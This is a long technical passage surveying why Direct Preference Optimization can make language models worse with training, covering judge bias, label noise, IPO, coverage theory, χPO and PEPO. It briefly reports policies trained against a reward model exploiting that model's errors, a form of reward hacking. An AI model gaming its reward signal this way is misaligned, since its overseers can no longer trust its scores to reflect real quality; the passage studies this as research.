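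The judge's bias also can't easily explain a fall in win rate. If GPT-4 favours long responses, a policy whose responses keep getting longer should keep gaining from that. If its win rate falls anyway, the responses have probably got worse in other ways by more than the fall shows, unless they have become so long that GPT-4 rates them lower for it.

In the scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues regressed each policy's log-ratios on the length of its own responses. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the two larger models, and more in policies with a small KL divergence than in those with a large one. This fits the early jump in length on the dialogue data. Length is an easy feature to learn, and a policy that has little capacity or stays close to the reference model seems to learn it first.

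### Loss and accuracy are poor guides to the peak

To find the peak win rate and stop training there, a developer could judge samples from every checkpoint, but this takes a lot of resources. The obvious alternatives that take less are the DPO loss on held-out pairs and the implicit reward accuracy, which is the share of those pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

Neither implicit reward accuracy nor the loss predicted win rate in the 63 runs. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries, while models of the same size showed no visible relationship. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with a better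 model.

A larger experiment from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. Language models judged the final policies on four chat benchmarks. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between a low validation loss and a high chat score was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On average, the setting with the lowest loss scored slightly worse than halfway between the best and worst settings in the grid. For the 0.6B model, it scored worst of all.

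Because losses at different values of β are not comparable, Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately at each β, using an average over their eleven chat and non-chat benchmarks. The correlations still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model. Scoring the policy's own responses early in training did help. After about 30% of training, the benchmark ranking of settings already had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking.

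DPO with a poor setting can produce a worse model than no preference training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats this as a known risk of DPO, and the grid shows roughly how large it is.

At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 Elo points above the worst, but only 176 points above the fine-tuned model that training started from. The worst setting was therefore about 120 points below the starting model, so the starting model would beat it in roughly two comparisons out of three. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes this kind of loss. The scores come from finished runs with one random seed each, so they don't show whether the worst policies had been better earlier in training.

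### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

In *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026), He, Guo and colleagues compared DPO directly with RLHF. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and used the result as both the starting point and the reference policy. For RLHF, they trained an explicit reward model on the same preferences, then optimised the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt (four here) and favours those that score above the group's average. They tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.5 for DPO and from 0.001 to 0.05 for GRPO. They used GPT-5.2 to compare 1,000 responses from each policy with the reference policy's, and measured the implicit reward's accuracy on another 1,000 held-out human comparisons.

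As the DPO policies moved further from the reference, they kept getting better at telling which of two existing responses people preferred. But their win rate peaked and then fell, which means the responses they wrote themselves were getting worse. This isn't ordinary overfitting, because their accuracy kept improving on held-out comparisons.

With GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together, with no fall over the range that He and colleagues tested. This is evidence that the decline doesn't come from the preference data alone. The win rate might still fall with more GRPO training, since Gao and colleagues found a reversal when they optimised against a reward model for long enough. In a wider set of runs, the accuracy of policies trained on fresh samples with a reward model dropped below 50% on held-out human comparisons at high KL divergence. He and colleagues take this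 as a sign that the policies were exploiting errors in the reward model.

Before its decline, DPO also had higher win rates than GRPO at a similar KL divergence. In the runs used to compare computing time, DPO finished at 84.4% and GRPO at 81.6%, and GRPO took about 60% longer, counting the time to train the reward model.

Each point on these curves is a run with a different regularisation setting, so they show win rate falling across values of β, not over time. The DPO run from the cost comparison was measured over time, and its win rate fell only slightly, from a peak of 84.7% to 84.4% at the end. Another DPO run, with settings chosen for a different method, ended at its peak of 83.1%. With a well-chosen β and learning rate, a developer might train for a full epoch without noticing a problem.

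He and colleagues report two other mismatches between how well a model ranks responses and how well it writes them. When they trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the dataset, accuracy levelled off at around half the data, while the win rate kept improving well beyond that. While developing their own method, which adds the implicit rewards of freshly sampled responses to DPO's training signal, they also checked how well the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses from the current policy. Its agreement with GPT-5.2 fell from 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through the epoch to 54.6% at the end, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

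### Can the judges be trusted?

Nearly all these win rates come from language models acting as judges, and a fault shared by the judges could distort the curves. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by having two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge the same responses. For policies with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' rankings of settings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. This agreement is reassuring, although two judges can share a bias. For policies with 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. This disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on results from very small models.

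A test that needs no judge is better still. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up or change records. For airline, retail and most banking tasks, the score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the model's own attempts. Each pair contrasts the actions at the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged.

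Tang tried 16 DPO configurations, varying β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and the table shows three. The column for chosen responses gives their implicit reward, which is negative when the policy assigns them a lower probability than the reference policy does.

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen responses | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
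| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score of the 16 |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The configurations with a β of 0.20 differ only in the number of steps. After 100 steps, the policy scored 0.072 on banking, slightly above its score of 0.058 before DPO. After 150 steps, it scored 0.01, even though the margin had grown from 2.83 to 3.93. The run that did severe damage in airline and retail had the largest margin of the three and ranked the most pairs correctly. Tang found that, of the statistics available during training, the most useful warning was the implicit reward of the chosen responses turning negative.

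There are only 97 banking tasks, so the drop is from about seven successes to one, and Tang reports no error bars. Unlike the early peak on Reddit summaries, this decline could partly be ordinary overfitting, because the model trained repeatedly on the same 161 pairs. At eight or more pairs per step, 100 steps means at least five passes over them, and 150 steps at least seven. But a judge's bias towards long answers can't explain the decline.

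### Stable runs and larger models

Some long runs show no collapse. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025)

 covers DPO training of two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on pairs of forecasts ranked by how events turned out. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, accuracy levelled off only in the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and the fourth for DeepSeek-R1. That is much longer than the quarter of an epoch at which the Pythia runs peaked. The training updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far the models could drift. The comparison is also loose, because "accuracy" here could mean the ranking of preference pairs and not the quality of new forecasts, and a policy can improve at ranking while its responses get worse.

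Most of the evidence for a decline comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and in the Pythia runs the larger models held up better. But at least one much larger model has collapsed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on several sets of preferences with β at 0.05. On one of these sets, which favoured self-expression values, the model began to end its responses by counting or repeating itself. The paper raised β to 0.2 for that set to fix this. The learning rate was 40 times the one in the Pythia runs, so large steps may have contributed to the collapse as much as anything about the model's size.

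## First explanation: the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart

However large the margin on a pair already is, increasing it lowers the DPO loss a little more, so every update on the pair pushes the two responses further apart. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can cancel the restraint β should provide.

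### When everyone prefers the same response

Suppose that every judge prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring A equals 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy under the RLHF objective satisfies

π*(B | x) / π*(A | x) = ( π_ref(B | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) · exp( −( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

If the difference in reward is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every positive β. The best policy then never gives response B, whether β is 0.01 or 100, because a finite KL penalty can't outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

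The problem arises even before preferences are unanimous. One extra point of reward raises a 50% preference to 73%, but a 98.2% preference only to 99.3%. RLHF and DPO give these two changes equal weight, although the second wins over only about one judge in a hundred.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three responses and no language model. Their dataset contained one comparison of each pair, and the results gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the top response nearly all the probability at every β they tried.

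### One label looks like a consensus

People often disagree about which response is better, but most preference datasets don't capture this disagreement. Suppose 70% of people would choose A over B. If only one person labels the pair, the dataset records a unanimous preference, usually for A and sometimes for B. With three labellers, all three will still agree 37% of the time.

When a prompt has only one comparison, the rejected response has lost its only comparison, so the best fit to the data gives it zero probability. Many preference labels are also doubtful. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preferences were incorrect or ambiguous. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for Anthropic's dialogue data.

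*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the target gap is logit(p) / β, where p is the probability that a label favours the chosen response. At β = 0.1, a true preference of 70% needs a gap of 8.5, which makes the policy's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one about 4,800 times the reference policy's. Predicting a 99% preference needs a gap of 46, which multiplies the odds by about 9 × 10¹⁹, and unanimous labels have no finite target gap.

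Training never reaches an infinite gap, because the updates shrink as the margin grows. If each step raises the margin in proportion to the weight in the gradient, reaching a predicted preference of 99.9% takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 99%. The final gap therefore depends on how long training lasts as well as on β.

### Why an explicit reward model suffers less

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss and has the same infinite target. Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem in practice because it underfits. Developers regularise reward models and stop training them early, so the scores stay finite.

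Suppose the reward model finishes training with A scoring 2 points above B. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards a gap of 20 if β is 0.1, or a gap of 2 if β is 1. Training the policy for longer brings it closer to that gap but doesn't change the reward difference, so β still determines the target gap. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so extra training increases the reward difference and moves the policy at the same time.

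RLHF also applies a separate KL penalty to the responses the policy generates. *C2-DPO* shows that the DPO loss can be derived from a different optimisation problem, in which the KL constraint covers only the responses in the training data.

### IPO aims at a fixed gap

Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. Let w(y) be the chance that a judge prefers response y to another response drawn from the source that supplied the training pairs. The objective becomes

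E[ w(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

This is the RLHF objective with w as the reward, so the formula for the best policy still applies. Writing h for the log-ratio of A minus the log-ratio of B, the best policy satisfies

h = ( w(A) − w(B) ) / β

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1/β, however strongly people agree.

Measuring w directly would take many comparisons per response. Azar and colleagues prove that, on average over the source of the pairs, fitting this equation is equivalent to minimising ( h − I/β )², where I is 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 if the judge prefers B. Each preference pair supplies two such terms. With the chosen response as A, the term is ( h − 1/β )². With the two responses swapped, the gap changes sign and I is 0, so the term is h². The average of the two is

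½ · [ ( h − 1/β )² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. What remains is the IPO loss:

( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it is under the reference policy. Once the gap passes 5, the loss rises again and training pulls the gap back towards 5. At the same gap, a DPO update still pushes the two responses apart with about three quarters of its initial strength.

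β also regains its effect. Take two responses that start out equally likely, and suppose everyone prefers the first. The best IPO policy gives it a probability of 99.3% when β is 0.1 and 62% when β is 1. The best DPO policy gives it 100% in both cases.

Papers scale the IPO loss differently. In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues wrote it as (margin − 1)², which makes the target gap 1/β, or 10 when β is 0.1. Im and Li use (margin − ½)², which gives the original target, or 5 when β is 0.1. The same β can therefore give a target gap twice as large in one paper as in another.

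### Label smoothing and other finite targets

Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. The smoothed loss is 1 − ε times the loss for the recorded label plus ε times the loss for the opposite label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that this subtracts ε from the weight in DPO's gradient. The weight reaches zero when the policy predicts the recorded preference with probability 1 − ε, and turns negative beyond that. With ε and β both at 0.1, the loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of about 22.

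The table shows the gap that minimises each loss at β = 0.1, given how a pair's labels divide.

| Labels favouring the chosen response | DPO | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite target | 22 | 5 |

A pair with a single label falls in the last row, however people in general would split between the two responses. If the true preference is 70%, IPO and label smoothing still set too large a target for the pair, but they limit the error.

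SLiC also stops pushing once the margin reaches 1, which is a gap of 10 at this β. Unlike IPO, it doesn't pull back a pair that has passed that point.

A fixed target is the same for an obvious preference as for a marginal one. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) instead trains an explicit reward model and uses a squared loss to match the policy's margin on each pair to the difference between the model's two scores. Every target is finite, and a clear preference can have a larger target than a marginal one. The method also works on unlabelled pairs. But the paper acknowledges that it requires a reliable reward model, which developers still have to learn from noisy preferences. A more cautious version trains the policy against the worst case among several plausible reward models.

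Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response. Their loss subtracts a larger amount from the margin when the preference is stronger, then divides the result by a scale learned for the prompt. With length normalisation added, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its DPO counterpart in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another, and its responses were shorter on average. But the loss is still logarithmic and has no finite target, so bounding the margin can't explain this gain.

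### Does the endless push explain the decline?

The best evidence for this explanation is that IPO policies drifted and declined less than DPO policies in the 2024 scaling study, as one would expect if DPO's missing target were the problem.

In the study's version of the losses, SLiC stops pushing the two responses apart at the same margin that IPO targets, yet its policies declined much as DPO's did, so limiting the push is apparently not enough to prevent the decline. IPO may do better because it also pulls back pairs that overshoot the margin. Pairs can overshoot in SLiC when updates on other pairs change the shared parameters.

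IPO still declined in the two smaller models. This alone is only weak evidence against Azar and colleagues' explanation, because a finite target can still be very large. At β = 0.01, the study's IPO loss has a target gap of 100, which would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³.

The timing is harder to explain, because many win rates peaked before the policy had seen any pair twice. A single label has the effect of a unanimous judgement only if training repeats it. During the first pass, each batch is a fresh sample of judgements, so its gradient matches, on average, the gradient for the whole population of judgements. If people split 70 to 30 on some kind of comparison, about 30% of the updates on those pairs push the other way, and the target is the finite 8.5.

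Part of the argument still holds during the first pass through the training data. For example, if nearly everyone rejects rude responses, each new pair with a rude response pushes in the same direction, and the policy can keep widening that gap without seeing any pair again. But people agree much less often about Reddit summaries. Researchers in the 2020 study agreed with each other 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only about 10 at β = 0.1.

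Chowdhury and colleagues tested a case close to Azar and colleagues' unanimous one. They used a film-review task like the one in the DPO paper, with a sentiment classifier as the judge, but dropped pairs with nearly equal scores so that no label was in doubt. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 epochs. DPO's average reward was 0.99 out of 1 at all five checkpoints, from step 200 onwards. Unanimous labels therefore don't have to ruin a policy in a run of this length, although a sentiment score may not reflect other damage, such as repetitive text.

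With 40% of the labels flipped at random, DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400, still within the first epoch, and then settled at 0.88. IPO finished at 0.82 and label smoothing at 0.83, so the two losses with finite targets did worse than plain DPO.

The best method in this test has an even stronger push than DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the loss for the opposite label where label smoothing adds it:

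( (1 − ε) · loss for the recorded label − ε · loss for the opposite label ) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is the true error rate, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on correct labels. The weight in its gradient is DPO's weight plus ε / (1 − 2ε), so with ε at 0.1 it stays above 0.125 however large the margin gets. rDPO still finished at 0.99, level with DPO on clean labels. It should have done worst if endless pushing were the main source of harm.

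In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found the same order on a more realistic task. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for two epochs on about 20,000 comparisons of chat responses, flipping up to 30% of the labels. They used a reward model to compare each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. They gave both rDPO and label smoothing the true flip rate.

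| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Even the DPO column fits the explanation poorly. Randomly flipping labels lowers DPO's average target gap. If 99% of people prefer a response and 20% of labels are flipped, only about 79% of labels favour it, and the target gap at β = 0.1 falls from 46 to 13. In expectation, training on the flipped labels is identical to label smoothing on clean labels. If overly large targets were the main problem, a little noise might have helped, but flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate.

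The methods also learn at different speeds, which weakens these comparisons. With ε at 0.3, the initial gradient weight is 0.2 for label smoothing, 0.5 for DPO and 1.25 for rDPO, so some of the difference may reflect how much each policy had learned by the end. Luo and colleagues' win rates also describe finished policies, so they measure the harm from wrong labels more directly than the harm from longer training.

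Im and Li's results suggest that the choice of loss matters less than the quality of the data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with DPO, IPO and SLiC, flipping anywhere from none to half of the labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell similarly for all three losses. It fell less when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were further apart. But Im and Li measured only how well the models ranked responses, not how well the models wrote them.

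Recent methods try to correct labels one pair at a time. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin to estimate whether a label is correct, flipped or effectively a tie, and adjusts the loss to match. Luo and colleagues' method leaves a pair alone if the policy favours the response labelled as better, and reduces the pair's weight if the policy strongly favours the other. In their experiment, models trained with either method won between 53% and 55% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, at every flip rate. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, so its gain can't come from finding the wrong labels. The source of the gain is unclear, since smoothing all labels equally made results worse.

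There is also a limit to how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that, even with the true rewards known and flips as common as correct labels, the best possible test on a single label errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)), where d is the size of the true reward difference. For a 70% preference, the error rate is 30%. Catching every flip among 20,000 pairs would take reward differences of roughly 10, or preferences of about 99.995%. Collecting more labels per pair would lower this minimum error rate, which a new loss can't do.

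In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue that IPO doesn't enforce the KL penalty either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Their method adds a separate term that keeps up the probability of the examples used to train the reference policy.

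## Second explanation: the data say nothing about most responses

A finite target gap limits how far two compared responses move apart, but it does not constrain any other response. The example with A, B and C showed this for a single comparison under DPO. It also holds for IPO and SLiC, because their losses too depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues extended the argument to whole datasets in their 2024 scaling study and proposed that it explains why win rates declined.

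### What the comparisons leave open

The argument treats the dataset as a matrix called Q, a grid of numbers with one row for each comparison and one column for each possible response to each prompt. A row has +1 in the chosen response's column, −1 in the rejected response's column and 0 everywhere else. Let v be the list of the policy's log-ratios, one for each column. Multiplying a row by v gives the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so the margins of all the pairs are

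β · Q · v

The loss depends on v only through these margins.

Adding another list of numbers, u, to v leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged if Q · u is zero. The lists with this property make up the null space of Q. This space is enormous because the study's 92,000 comparisons can fix at most 92,000 independent quantities, while v has roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ entries per prompt, even counting only responses of 200 tokens.

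The new log-ratios must still give probabilities that add up to one. One way to ensure this is to lower the log-ratios of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount and move the freed probability to a response that appears in no comparison. The margins don't change, and the uncompared response's column contains only zeros, so the loss stays the same. The amount can vary freely, so infinitely many policies fit the data equally well, and some of them almost never produce any of the compared responses.

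Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt, three possible responses and two comparisons, in which the first and second responses each beat the other once. The loss is lowest when the margin is zero. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability therefore minimises the loss. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both have an average loss of 0.693. The loss stays the same as the first two probabilities shrink equally towards zero and the policy approaches (0, 0, 1), which always gives the third response, even though it was in neither comparison.

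The contradiction matters only because it gives the loss a lowest point, which a single unopposed label does not. Probability is free to move with or without the contradiction. For one pair, *C2-DPO* describes this freedom as a single equation in two unknown probabilities, and notes that the equation also holds when both are close to zero.

### The part of the loss that DPO cuts short

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the freedom to one part of the DPO loss. Suppose a share p of judges prefer the first of two responses, and let m be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The average loss on the pair is

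½ · [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ] − ( p − ½ ) · m

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if a coin toss decided the label. It is lowest when m is zero, so it pulls the two log-ratios together. The rest of the expression pushes m in the direction that most judges favour.

Only the push needs labels. The pull could apply to any two responses, including ones that nobody has compared. If it applied to every pair, it would be at its lowest only when the policy equalled the reference policy. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs.

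Guo and colleagues prove that when the pull covers every response and a best policy exists, all unseen and tied responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Responses that won more than they lost have a higher ratio, and those that lost more have a lower one. In the contradictory example, two responses are tied and the third is unseen, so all three ratios must be equal and the only solution is the reference policy.

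Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the method treats all the unseen responses as a single response. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which is easy to compute. This controls the total probability of the unseen responses, but not how that probability is divided among them.

### A tree small enough to check

In a real language model, nobody can list all the responses that gained probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore built a tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options. This gives only 27 possible sequences, so they could track the probability of every one throughout training.

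They first fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three example sequences. Then they trained it on a single preference between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, often to just a few of them. The chosen sequence could lose most of its probability along with the rejected one. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, and three repeats with the same β gave different outcomes. This variation is what one would expect if the loss permits many solutions and chance determines which one a run reaches.

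IPO's result shows that a finite target gap doesn't prevent the shift. But the experiment was designed to make the shortage of data more extreme than usual. It also can't show that the policy got worse, because the sequences in the tree have no measure of quality.

### Coverage

How much harm this freedom can do depends on coverage, or how well the data represent the responses that a policy might give. Theorists of reinforcement learning measure it with a concentrability coefficient. If the pairs came from the reference policy, a policy π has the coefficient

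C(π) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where the average is over responses sampled from π. The coefficient is 1 if π is the reference policy. If π always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, it is 1,000. Roughly speaking, estimating that policy's reward to a given accuracy takes 1,000 times as many pairs.

Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one particular policy, usually a good one that training should match. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient of any policy that the model could represent. Suppose a dataset contains many good and bad answers in English but none in Latin. A good policy that always answers in English can have a small coefficient. The model could also represent a policy that always answers in Latin, and that policy's coefficient is huge. A method whose guarantee depends on all-policy concentrability needs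 enough Latin answers in the data to rule out the Latin policy.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO belongs to this demanding class. Their condition, global coverage, requires the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) to stay below a fixed limit for every response and every policy. If it holds, a DPO policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to that limit times the typical error in its implicit reward. Without global coverage, a DPO policy can do arbitrarily badly on that objective even when its implicit reward is almost perfect on the reference policy's responses.

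The counterexample has three possible responses, but the reference policy gives only two of them. Suppose it gives each of the two half the time, both have a true reward of zero, and β is 0.1. A policy whose implicit reward is 0.001 too low on both gives each a probability of 0.495, which leaves 1% for the third response. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

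A language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio can't actually be infinite, but the limit on it is still too large for the guarantee to be useful. Among 10⁹⁴⁰ responses, at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴⁰ or less. To cover a policy that always gives that response, the limit would have to be at least 10⁹⁴⁰.

RLHF needs less coverage than DPO if its reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 20, so only policies within that distance need good coverage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score. Developers prevent this by clipping or normalising scores. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound, and DPO applies no KL penalty to sampled responses.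 This difference is consistent with the experiment in which GRPO's win rate kept rising while DPO's fell, although both were trained on the same preferences.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is part of the problem. A reward function learned from the reference policy's responses may be wrong about another policy's responses. They prove that its average error on those responses is at most proportional to the square root of the other policy's coefficient C, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

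A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has twice the KL divergence of one that always gives a one-in-a-thousand response (13.8 against 6.9), but the possible error in its reward is 32 times as large. Because the penalty grows more slowly than the possible error, a policy whose reward is overestimated gains more and more by moving towards rare responses.

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises with C. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. With the χ² penalty, the limit is about 11 times. They call this approach pessimism, meaning that a high reward counts for less when little data supports it.

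An example with four responses shows how this matters. The reference policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Another common response is worthless. The other two responses are rare. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. The learner knows that one of the rare responses is excellent but not which one.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and each of the two rare responses has a probability of 1 in 2,000. There is a 14% chance that neither appears in any pair. The learner then can't tell from the data which one is excellent, and may pick the wrong one. If it does, and β is 0.05, the DPO policy gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. The policy with the χ² penalty gives it about 0.5% of the time and gives the safe response almost all the rest of the time.

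Raising β would prevent DPO's failure here, but a higher β also keeps the policy close to the reference when the learned reward is right. In a more elaborate version of the example, DPO fails at every β.

### χPO

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. Let z be the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability. DPO uses β · log z as the implicit reward, and χPO uses β · ( z + log z ). The loss on a pair becomes

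−log σ( β · [ z_chosen + log z_chosen − z_rejected − log z_rejected ] )

with the expression inside σ clipped so that it can't exceed a fixed size. The added z comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that they keep because the χ² penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula linking reward to policy.

At z = 20, log z is 3 and z + log z is 23. A response that has become 20 times as likely therefore has a much larger implicit reward under χPO than under DPO, so the policy can fit a preference with a much smaller change in probability. If β is 0.1 and the rejected response's probability does not change, DPO has to make the chosen response 22,000 times as likely to reach a margin of 1, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. For small z the logarithm dominates, and the two methods lower a response's probability in much the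 same way.

The added term also penalises lowering the probabilities of both responses together. If the chosen response has a ratio of 10 and the rejected one a ratio of 1, halving both ratios leaves DPO's margin unchanged, but in χPO the expression in square brackets falls from 11.3 to 6.8, so the loss rises.

χPO does not remove the freedom altogether. In the contradictory example, any policy that gives the first two responses equal ratios still fits perfectly, including one that nearly always gives the third. The guarantee deals with this by other means. Responses that the reference policy gives often will turn up in a large enough dataset. For rare ones, the theorem assumes that no policy's implicit rewards for two responses to the same prompt differ by more than some bound V. This limits z to at most 1 + V/β. With V at 2 and β at 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in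 a million can never exceed 21 in a million.

With n pairs and a suitable β, the theorem limits χPO's shortfall in true reward against any chosen policy to roughly

V · exp(2R) · √( C · log( N / δ ) / n )

Here C is that policy's own coefficient, R is the largest possible true reward, N is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This is a single-policy guarantee because it doesn't depend on the coverage of the other policies χPO might have produced.

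It comes with conditions:

- The reference policy must have generated the pairs, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The model must be able to represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- Training must actually find the policy with the lowest loss.
- The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without that knowledge gives a weaker bound, with C squared.

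The factor exp(2R) is also large unless rewards are small. At R = 5, it is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model, and earlier guarantees also contain it.

The χPO experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the average win rate of the final policies over three random seeds.

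| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is far less sensitive to long training and to a small β. However, its best result is no better than DPO's after one epoch at β = 0.05, given standard errors of one to two points. It also lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at that β. The policies trained with χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO policies with the same β, so part of the benefit may come simply from moving less. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate this from any benefit of moving in a better direction.

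### PEPO

χPO measures coverage by the reference policy's probabilities, which makes sense only if that policy wrote the responses. Many datasets break this assumption. In UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preference data, the responses come from a range of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain.

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), a method from February 2026, does not need those probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes how it splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then scores each response by the lowest implicit reward it gets from any member of the ensemble. The members' rewards should be similar when the data are sufficient to determine them and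 differ when they are not, in which case taking the minimum lowers the score.

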